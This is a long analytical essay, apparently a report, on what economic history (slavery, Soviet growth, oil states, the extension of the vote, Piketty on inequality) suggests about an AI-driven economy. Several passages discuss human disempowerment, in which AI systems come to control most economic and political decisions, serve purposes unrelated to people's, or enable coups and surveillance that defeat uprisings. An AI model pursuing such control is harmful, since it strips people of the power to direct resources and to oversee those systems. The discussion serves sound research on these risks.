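Slavery in the American South was abolished while it still made money. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that Southern slave farms were about 35% more efficient than family farms in the North. That figure is disputed, partly because it relies on the 1860 census, which followed an exceptionally good cotton crop. But most economic historians accept that slavery was profitable for the owners and showed no sign of dying out by itself.

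Britain acted against its own commercial interest when it abolished its slave trade in 1807. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argues that the Caribbean sugar colonies' share of British trade was still high and that Britain gave up a growing business by abolishing the trade. Drescher was replying to the historian Eric Williams, who had argued that Britain acted because the colonies were in decline. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in most of the empire. It paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave the former slaves nothing.

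Abolition in the United States took a war, and economic strength mattered in that war. The North had more than twice the South's population and about nine tenths of the country's manufacturing. However, the North had led economically for decades without ending slavery. The war began because the political conflict over slavery's expansion led southern states to secede.

Slavery also shows that measured efficiency is a poor guide to who benefits. Former slaves in the South worked far fewer hours once they were free to choose. Some of the output that made plantations look efficient came from work that nobody would have done willingly at the wages on offer. An AI-driven economy could similarly have high output per unit of input even though most people would prefer a different economy.

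### Soviet growth

The Soviet economy once seemed likely to overtake its rivals but didn't. The government held down consumption and put the savings into heavy industry. Its seizures of grain contributed to a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933. Output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1950s, by US estimates, but by only about 2% a year in the early 1980s.

In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer traced much of the slowdown in Soviet growth to diminishing returns to capital. The Soviet Union increased its stock of machinery much faster than its workforce. Machinery could not easily replace workers (Easterly and Fischer estimated an elasticity of substitution of only about 0.4), so labour became a bottleneck. Productivity growth could have offset this, as it did in richer countries, but Soviet planners were much better at adding capacity, such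 as new steel mills, than at improving production methods.

Slow growth did not quickly weaken the Soviet Union. With perhaps half of America's output, it could match American military spending by spending about twice as large a share of its output on the military. Economic failure was one cause of its breakup in 1991, but its leaders had also decided not to hold it together by force.

Many observers in the 1950s extrapolated from rapid Soviet growth and wrongly expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States. A few years of unusually fast growth in an AI-driven economy would be equally poor evidence of lasting dominance if some input remained scarce. But if machines can replace labour, the particular problem that Easterly and Fischer identified would disappear, and forced saving would work much better than it did in the Soviet Union.

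### Whether an early lead in AI could become dominance

In most of these contests, the resources a state could mobilise mattered more than its income per person. Until now, large resources have required a large population. If machines did the work, that would no longer be true, so a small lead in AI might grow into a large lead in power.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how this could happen. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that output follows

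Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If one bloc starts at 60 and another at 40, and k is 0.001, they begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

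The smaller bloc almost triples its output but still becomes insignificant next to the larger one. This result depends on the assumption that larger economies grow faster. That assumption fails in the simplest economy of self-replicating machines, but it holds if, for example, a larger economy can fund more research and keep the results to itself.

Countries that trade freely with one another can compete as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries together would form a larger bloc. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during its industrialisation and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold figure seems high, since Maddison's estimates put Britain's share at about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. A comparable gain relative to the rest of the world would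 take the United States only to about half.

No country makes everything it needs. The machines that print advanced chips, for instance, come from the Netherlands. A sudden end to trade might cut a country's output to a third, but Forethought points out that a country growing fast enough would soon recover. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months.

Forethought takes more seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Even if American firms had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. An American AI system would earn the most by telling German engineers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose income and some of their customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Forethought concludes that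 a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, would restrict authoritarian countries' access to AI.

A reader's comment on an online copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to get harder because, if AI systems do all the sensitive research, no employees can leak it and no human spy can join the team. The commenter thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Those exceptions matter because rulers facing a rising rival have often chosen war or blockade. Technology has also spread despite efforts to contain it. Britain banned the export of much of its textile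 machinery until 1843, but by then other countries had been building cotton mills for decades.

### Autocracies and democracies

The Soviet Union tried to outgrow its rivals by making its people consume less, and another autocracy could do the same. With self-replicating machines, limiting consumption would raise growth for as long as land and other resources stayed plentiful. Democracies whose voters insist on consuming more of what machines produce would therefore grow more slowly.

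A small difference in growth rates could be decisive. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* reports an estimate that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. A well-regulated democracy could therefore grow richer at an unprecedented rate and still fall behind. If it doubled every twelve months and an autocracy of the same initial size doubled every ten, the autocracy would be four times as large after ten years.

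But autocrats don't necessarily save more. They can spend on palaces and on keeping their supporters loyal, while rich investors in a democracy may reinvest nearly everything. The record so far favours democracies. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming democratic raises a country's output per head by about 20% after 25 years. Some of this gain seems to come from better schooling and health, which raise output mainly by making workers more productive. That part of the gain would shrink if machines did the work, so the finding is only modestly reassuring.

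Democracies could also decline if governments hand more political decisions to AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Trammell said that reserving lawmaking and judging for people is a transitional custom. People have lived under many political systems, from small bands to empires, and he thinks AI-run government will probably outcompete the alternatives once it is much more efficient than they are.

The earlier cases partly support this, since governments have often had to change their form under pressure from stronger rivals. But "efficient" can mean many things. The Hanseatic League lost partly because nobody could rely on its promises, and an AI-run state that others couldn't trust would also struggle to find allies. However, an AI-run state might be unusually trustworthy because, as Trammell notes elsewhere, it may be much easier to bind an AI system to a policy than to bind a person.

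### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell explains that poor countries have plenty of workers who lack good equipment and methods, and that they can import both instead of inventing them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse these gains.

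The industrial formula K^(1/3) × L^(2/3) shows why poor countries tend to catch up. If a rich country has eight machines per worker and a poor one has one, the rich country produces only twice as much per worker, but an extra machine adds four times as much output in the poor country as in the rich one. Investors therefore have a reason to put their money in the poor country, which narrows the gap, although bad government or weak schooling can keep investors away.

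Now suppose each machine produces the same amount wherever it is and needs no worker. Investors then gain nothing by choosing the poor country. If both countries reinvest the same share of their income from machines, the rich one will always have eight times as many machines per person. Once machines produce nearly everything, its income will also be eight times as high, instead of twice. Without catch-up growth, the income gap could therefore widen until it matched the gap in wealth.

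Countries with useful natural resources have another route. Trammell notes that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil, regardless of the local workforce. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to save natural resources as well as labour, which would reduce demand for what many poor countries sell.

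Imas suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that poor countries might skip a stage of development with AI, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany. This is more plausible if free AI models stay only a few months behind the best ones. Trammell would put more effort into buying shares in the AI economy, through government funds or subsidies to citizens, because AI could arrive too fast for retraining to keep up. A poor country that owned enough machines abroad could grow richer even if no factories moved there. But poor countries have little to invest, and shares are cheapest before anyone knows which companies will succeed.

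### People on both sides

In all of these cases, people ran both the losing and the winning systems, so the losers could often find a role in the winning one. A forager could marry into a farming village, a samurai could become a civil servant, and a Hanseatic merchant could pay taxes to a prince and keep trading. If AI did the work and made the decisions in the winning system, people from the losing one might find no role in it.

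The winning systems also produced things for people, though often for very few of them. British mills served their customers and owners, and plantations served the planters. Each displacement changed which people worked, made decisions and benefited. No past economy has served purposes other than people's, so we have no precedent for judging how well one would compete. The historical record better supports the narrower claim that rivals can force a state to adopt their methods, which would apply to AI even if people kept making every important decision.

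People who controlled the state could also refuse a profitable system. Members of Parliament voted to end the slave trade because they had the power to do so and cared about something other than profit. People could still make that kind of choice in an AI-driven economy if they controlled the government. If AI made the political decisions as well, the choice would depend on what its designers had built it to value and on whether anyone could still overrule it.

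## Economic usefulness and political rights

People can refuse a profitable system only while they control the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have this control largely because states need their work, taxes and military service, and that AI could remove this need. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of this claim, mostly while studying other questions.

### How need could turn into rights

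Four things have to happen before a state's need for people gives them rights.

1. The state needs something from them, such as money, soldiers or order.
2. They can withhold it, usually by acting together.
3. The rulers find it cheaper to give way than to use force.
4. The rulers grant something lasting, such as the vote, instead of a single payment.

Workers can be essential to an economy and still lack political rights. The plantations of the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no rights because their owners could force them to work. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than 90% of the workforce, but they cannot vote, and the government can deport those who strike.

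The argument about AI also depends on the process working in reverse, with people losing their rights once the state stops needing them. But states might have first granted the vote because they needed people and kept it for other reasons, in which case it could survive after the need ends.

### Oil revenue and democracy

Rentier states come closest to showing what happens when a government can do without its citizens' taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He tested whether exports of oil, gas and coal, as a share of the economy, predicted how democratic a country was five years later, after allowing for its income, religion and earlier political system. On a 0-to-10 democracy scale, a country as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect.

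Exports of food and other crops did not make countries less democratic. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private sellers, whereas oil and mineral extraction employs few people and pays the state directly.

Ross also tested possible reasons for the effect. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when he allowed for the share of revenue that governments raised from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, by 7% when he allowed for government consumption, and by 6% when he allowed for military spending. Most of the effect remained unexplained. His tax measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on companies, so it cannot show whether a government that taxed only AI companies would still have to answer to its citizens.

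Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and when we compare countries, we can mistake the effects of those differences for the effect of oil. Researchers usually address this by comparing each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built their study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, around this objection and collected data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Democracy tended to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them, while the two rose together in 19 and showed no clear pattern in 26. Their statistical models, which covered up to 163 countries, also showed no harm to democracy from oil.

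Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars), and by 1949 only four did. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate, governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil protects dictators by giving them money, it should have had little effect before they received it.

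Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil were more than twice as likely to become democratic as those with it, and five times as likely if the threshold for significant oil is $500 per person. The effect also appears when Andersen and Ross compare each country with itself over time.

They also identify a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the 53 countries, which was to look only at the oil states without comparing them to similar states that had no oil. If oil states gain 10 points on a democracy scale while similar states without oil gain 30, the oil states have become more democratic, but oil may still have held them back.

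Andersen and Ross make the stronger argument in this exchange, but they lack the data to prove that nationalisation caused the change. Their results also depend on the year they assume the change happened. They estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

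Latin America doesn't fit the general pattern. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Dunning explains that oil can make elections less frightening for the rich, because a government can satisfy poor voters without taxing wealthy landowners. AI would have this effect only if the state owned much of it, because if the rich owned it, satisfying poor voters would mean taxing them.

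The oil evidence is more worrying for people in dictatorships than for those in democracies. Andersen and Ross note that in other studies oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross likewise concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

The theory of taxation also helps predict who would gain influence if citizens lost it. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that European monarchs gave the most say to people whose wealth was easy to move or hide, because the monarchs could hardly tax them without their consent. By the same logic, a state that relied on AI revenue would still bargain with its taxpayers, but they would be companies that could threaten to build their next data centre abroad.

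### The threat of revolution

Citizens who pay no taxes can still riot. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers who feared a revolution gave people the vote instead of money because they could not credibly promise to keep paying once the threat had passed.

Suppose the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. The rulers pay them 10 in those years and nothing in others, while a revolution would gain the poor 4 every year. If they can threaten one in every two years, the payments average 5 and they have no reason to revolt. If they can threaten only one in every ten, the payments average 1, so they should revolt while they have the chance. The rulers can prevent this by extending the vote, if it lets the poor secure 5 every year, and they are better off losing 5 a year than losing everything.

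In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can always threaten revolution may be less likely to get the vote, because the rulers have to keep paying them even if they can't vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance decades before its parliament controlled the government.

The model's most important feature for the argument about AI is that the poor only have to be dangerous, even if nobody needs their work.

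Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. From August 1830, farm labourers across England rioted and smashed threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work. The Swing riots, as they are known, peaked between two general elections, and the second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on extending the vote. The House of Commons had just approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301, too narrow a margin to get it through the House of Lords.

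Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Pro-reform parties gained more seats where there had been more riots nearby. By the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of those parties' gains across England.

The riots might have broken out in places that were already turning towards reform. To address this, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots near each constituency from its travel time to Sevenoaks in Kent, because the unrest spread from there along roads. This method and another that matches similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large as the simplest estimate. The top of that range implies that the reformers would have lost ground without the riots, so the lower figures are easier to believe. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which is some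 evidence that the affected places were not already turning towards reform.

The labourers did not get the vote. The Act gave it mainly to men with property above a certain value, and raised the electorate from about 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. The government put down the riots, hanged 19 men and shipped almost 500 to Australia. So the riots are good evidence that fear of revolution can lead to reform, but the people who cause the fear may not benefit.

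The labourers were frightening just as machines were making their winter work unnecessary. People who lose their jobs to AI could have the same kind of influence for as long as governments fear unrest. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

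### Elites who wanted a wider vote

Fear may not have been the only reason elites extended the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many existing voters gained from the change, because politicians could no longer win elections by handing out favours.

Suppose a town government has 100 to spend, either on favours for a bare majority of voters or on a sewer worth 1.5 to every resident. With 100 voters, favours give 51 of them about 2 each, so promising favours wins elections. If the vote is extended to 1,000 residents, favours for a bare majority come to only about 0.2 each, so promising the sewer wins. The original voters gain from the extension, because their average benefit rises from 1 to 1.5. Lizzeri and Persico point to the rise in British towns' spending on clean water, sewers and paving later in the nineteenth century.

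Both theories may be partly right about 1832. According to Aidt and Franck, Whig leaders had favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly from conviction and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, their earlier study of the vote in Parliament, also found some popular support for the reform. The riots seem to have given politicians who already wanted change the majority they needed.

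If Lizzeri and Persico are right, the owners of an AI-driven economy might want to keep elections as a way to get honest courts and good public health. This motive would be weaker if they could buy most of what they needed privately. The owners of a fully automated economy might also live far from everyone else, which would protect them from diseases like cholera that nineteenth-century factory owners could not easily escape.

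### Mass armies

Military need is easier to trace because armies have both grown and shrunk. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made huge armies possible by moving and supplying them. In the late twentieth century, missiles and aircraft that could strike accurately from a distance made such armies less useful. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, had little effect on the share of the population that states mobilised.

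A much older example suggests that weapons can affect who holds power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes it from the political scientist McInnes and his co-authors. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite with chariots could fight with it, which concentrated power. Inequality fell when iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm large numbers of foot soldiers.

In modern times, the vote has often followed military service. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, which increased the electorate from under 8 million to over 21 million. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and did not elect a national parliament until 1906, and Swiss women got the national vote in 1971 without having to serve.

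The decline of mass armies is a rare test of what happens when a state stops needing something from its people. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. This is encouraging, though both governments still needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and volunteer to fight.

They also needed soldiers who would obey. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Drago and Laine expect AI armies to put control in fewer hands, because a commander would no longer need many people to cooperate. They are unsure whether AI armies would make coups easier, since software could also enforce rules about who may give which orders.

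### Schools before votes

States may have provided mass schooling because they needed capable citizens, or because newly enfranchised voters demanded it. Agustina Paglayan tested the second explanation in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), using data on 109 countries over 200 years. State-run primary schooling typically began almost a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries, most children already had access to primary school when democracy arrived, and democracy then made little or no difference to enrolment on average.

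This supports the idea that states school children for their own reasons. But in *Raised to Obey* (2024), Paglayan argues that rulers often expanded schooling after civil wars and rebellions to teach obedience. If so, the state did not always need its schools to produce skilled workers.

A government with no use for workers could therefore still want schools to keep people loyal. Drago and Laine, by contrast, think governments would have no incentive to pay for schools that produced nothing they could tax, though they accept that parents would still want human teachers. If Paglayan is right, schools might well survive, but their survival would be little evidence that people still had any power.

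### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the oil argument to AI. In their view, governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn money for them and can affect whether they stay in power. When AI can do the work, neither governments nor companies gain from investing in people, a situation Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse". Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and their customers, much as rentier states live on oil.

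They expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has a reason to prepare other industries, but AI keeps improving, which weakens that reason. Oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and drillers. A country that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could also fall behind rivals that reinvested the money.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Revenue data would show whether a government had become less dependent on its citizens' work, but not how it treated them, since Norwegians and Saudis have very different political rights.

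Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are extremely poor despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But a government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground, and Congo has suffered decades of war, so it is a poor example of a state with plenty of income and no need for its people.

They take a more useful comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year. Both had been very poor in the early 1970s, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since that decade. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

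Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so economic usefulness cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt use oil money to win people over. Oman's sultan faced such a threat when he fought a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that the threat of revolt will protect people in future, because AI surveillance could detect plots early and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising.

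If the threat of revolt protected Omanis, losing their jobs to AI would not endanger people like them unless they also lost the ability to threaten their rulers. Machines that could do all work could presumably police a country too. But police robots could also arrive earlier, and people would then lose this protection while the economy still needed them.

### Norway and Botswana

Some countries with large resource incomes have stayed democratic. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

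Ross's estimates are consistent with this for rich countries. He considers a country of 20 million people with no oil exports that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. The country loses 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if income per person is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

But Norway does not show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people. About 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most adults work. Norwegians run the oil industry, collect the taxes and staff the police. They also built their democracy long before they had oil income that could have weakened it.

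Botswana is a harder case for the theory because it was very poor at independence in 1966 and found diamonds a year later. In 1995 its mineral exports equalled 35% of its economy, the highest on Ross's list. His estimate implies that this should have lowered its democracy score by about 1.6 points, yet it has held regular elections throughout. Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson credit this partly to older institutions, including village assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs.

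In 2024 the party that had governed Botswana since independence lost an election and handed over power peacefully. But diamond sales had already slumped, and the government was short of money. Voters had never removed a government during a diamond boom, so the result does not show that they could control a rentier state at its richest.

Kuwait may be a closer comparison, because foreigners do most of the work there. The government provides its citizens with secure jobs, housing subsidies and free health care. Kuwaitis have elected a parliament with real powers for most of the time since 1963, but in 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. Citizens remained comfortable but lost much of their political influence, which resembles relative disempowerment.

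### Pensioners and paupers

Retired people are the most familiar example of people who keep political influence after they stop working. In almost every year since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. Politicians compete for pensioners' support because many pensioners vote, and almost nobody proposes taking away their right to vote.

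People who lived on public support have not always had secure political rights. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 barred men in towns from voting if they had received poor relief in the past year, and such exclusions lasted until 1918. Yet when Parliament introduced pensions in 1908, it ensured that nobody would lose the vote by collecting one. Pensioners and paupers both lived partly on other people's taxes, and differed mostly in status. Voters saw pensioners as deserving, and most expected to grow old themselves.

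Pensioners are safe partly because other people work. Workers pay for today's pensions in the hope of receiving their own later. Full automation would end this bargain between generations, and after a few decades nobody could claim to have earned support through a lifetime of work.

In one respect, people without jobs would be politically stronger than pensioners are today. Pensioners are a minority of voters, whereas after full automation nearly all voters would depend on something other than wages. They could easily outvote the owners of the machines, but getting the result carried out would be harder. Today, the officials who count votes and the police who enforce laws are people with parents and pensions of their own. If AI systems did those jobs, whether a majority could get its way would depend on whose instructions the systems followed.

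### Whether rights outlast their causes

Political rights can become easier to defend once people start using them. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that the 1832 Reform Act led people in newly represented areas to send more petitions to Parliament, partly because they had formed stronger civic organisations. Each extension of the vote may therefore have made the next one more likely. They also found that losing representation reduced activism, so people who lose some of their rights may be less able to defend the rest.

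People can also lose their rights while their labour is still needed. After the Civil War, black men in the American South gained the vote, and federal troops helped to protect it until 1877. From 1890, southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and other devices to remove black voters, although the southern economy depended on black labour throughout. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

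The example of the South therefore weakens the claim that economic usefulness protects political rights, but it doesn't improve the outlook for an AI-driven economy. Black southerners lost an ally with enough force to make the states obey the law. If AI replaced soldiers and police, everyone would depend on whoever controlled those systems to respect their rights, as black southerners had depended on the federal government.

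Citizens of ancient Rome lost their military importance and political power, but little else. The Republic relied on citizens to fight, and they elected its officials. After decades of civil war, the emperor Augustus built a permanent professional army, which drew more and more of its soldiers from outside Italy. In AD 14 his successor, Tiberius, moved the election of officials from the citizens to the Senate, and the historian Tacitus records hardly any protest. About 200,000 people in the city continued to receive free grain. The civil wars had already done much to weaken citizens' political power, so the new army was at most one cause of its loss.

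## Ownership, taxation and the limits of human control

The Romans who stopped electing their officials but kept their free grain lost influence without losing their livelihoods. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment when AI causes it. Dividends or public payments keep people well off, and may even make them richer, but AI systems control a growing share of economic decisions and resources. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations unrelated to what people want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is thriving.

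Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals of its own choosing. Somebody who cares only about their own comfort might accept that loss, but disempowerment would also leave people badly placed to resist if their living standards began to fall.

### Competition for land and energy

Living standards could fall if AI-driven firms outbid people for land and energy. Suppose a household spends 10% of its income on the land and energy that go into its food and home. Its income rises by 3% a year, but the cost of that land and energy rises by 10% a year because firms want them for data centres and solar farms. After about 35 years, the household needs its whole income to pay for the same food and housing, even though that income could buy nearly three times as many machine-made goods as before if their prices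 haven't changed.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that firms might stop making goods for people because AI operations are better customers. This alone seems less likely to cause hardship. A bakery whose customers can still pay has no reason to close when somebody builds a data centre, unless the data centre drives up the price of the bakery's flour, electricity or premises.

Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, so an AI-driven economy that kept expanding on Earth would eventually compete with food production. The households most at risk would be those whose income didn't rise with the price of land.

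### Why inequality might stop correcting itself

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to become increasingly concentrated because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in a December 2025 essay that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

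In the past, saving by the rich tended to limit inequality, because extra machines made workers scarcer. In the flexible production function from the start of the report, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight on capital of one third, doubling the number of machines raises total wages by 44% and lowers the owners' total income by 28%. In the economy of self-replicating machines, doubling the machines doubles the owners' income and leaves wages unchanged, so the richest savers can keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

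How much this would matter depends on who owns the machines at the start. Trammell and Patel give the distribution of American households' publicly traded shares in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Portion of all shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

If all income came from capital and followed this distribution, the average household in the poorer half would receive 2% of the national average. Total income would have to grow 50-fold before that household received as much as the average household does today, which would take 28 years at 15% growth. Even this assumes that poorer households reinvest as large a fraction of their income as rich ones, which would be hard for people living on a fiftieth of the average.

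Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares. The highest they report for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth is now.

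In practice people hold different assets, and the poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to be poor investments in an automated economy, since robots have little use for them. A house may still protect its owner well against absolute disempowerment, because the owner doesn't have to pay a rising rent.

Many of the fastest-growing companies may also be closed to small investors. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel think this is partly because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology.

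### The advantage of patient savers

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder outcome. If everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return. Relative wealth then stays roughly fixed, so today's rich would remain rich without pulling further ahead.

Equal returns aren't enough for this, because people save different amounts. In the earlier example, machines produced half their own value each year and 5% of them wore out. If a family saves 40% of what its machines produce, its wealth grows by 15% a year. If another family starts with the same wealth but saves 44%, its wealth grows by 17% a year and is twice the first family's after about 40 years. A family that saves 10% only replaces the machines that wear out, so its wealth stays constant while the economy grows.

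Wages have allowed families to recover after one generation spent its fortune. In a fully automated economy, heirs who had sold their capital would have no income to rebuild from. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to rely more on trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital.

Charities could benefit from the same arithmetic. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If machines earn 45% a year after depreciation, a foundation that spends only the minimum grows by 40% a year. A charity that keeps reinvesting the rest could end up with a large share of the economy, and the output from that share would serve whatever human purpose the charity's founders chose.

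Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, agrees that unequal saving and unequal returns are needed to explain extreme concentrations of wealth. But he thinks inequality results mostly from political choices. He argues that revolts, unions and elections have produced a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century, despite strong opposing forces.

### Taxing the machines

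Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be almost the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global, but they think it would be easier to justify than it is today, since high earnings would no longer reward hard work.

Suppose a government takes 25% of what machines produce and gives it to people who spend it all. Owners still save 40% of their after-tax income, but their savings fall from 40% of output to 30%, and growth falls from 15% a year to 10%. A rival country that starts at the same size and has no such tax doubles relative to the taxed one about every 16 years, and after 50 years it is nine times as large.

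The taxed country's output has still grown more than a hundredfold in those 50 years, and so have the payments to its people. The tax protects them from absolute disempowerment as long as the rival leaves them alone and doesn't buy up the resources they need.

The calculation also leaves out capital flight. Investors can avoid a tax by putting all their new investment in another country, without moving the robots they already own. Suppose they start with equal amounts in two countries and old machines don't wear out. If their total capital grows by 5% a year, the untaxed country has twice as much as the taxed one after about eight years, or about three years if it grows by 15%. Factories that need no workers could also be built almost anywhere, including in international waters.

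Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. Trammell and Patel give the example of a 2010 US law that subjected foreign banks to a 30% levy on certain payments unless they reported their American customers. The law ended much of Switzerland's banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland's economy is small. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too powerful to threaten.

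Progress towards a global tax has been slow. In 2024 Brazil proposed a minimum tax on billionaires to the G20 group of large economies, which discussed it but didn't adopt it. Piketty thinks some coalition of countries may yet adopt one, and points out that progressive income taxes also seemed unrealistic shortly before governments introduced them.

Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it. But a tax on land and natural resources can't raise more than they earn, which is currently about 5% of income. Such a tax could keep people out of poverty in a very rich economy, but would do little to limit the largest fortunes.

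### Albrecht's reply

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a tax on capital can hurt workers even if every country adopts it. Owners couldn't avoid the tax by moving their money abroad, but they could save less. He assumes that in the long run people save only if they earn some minimum return after tax.

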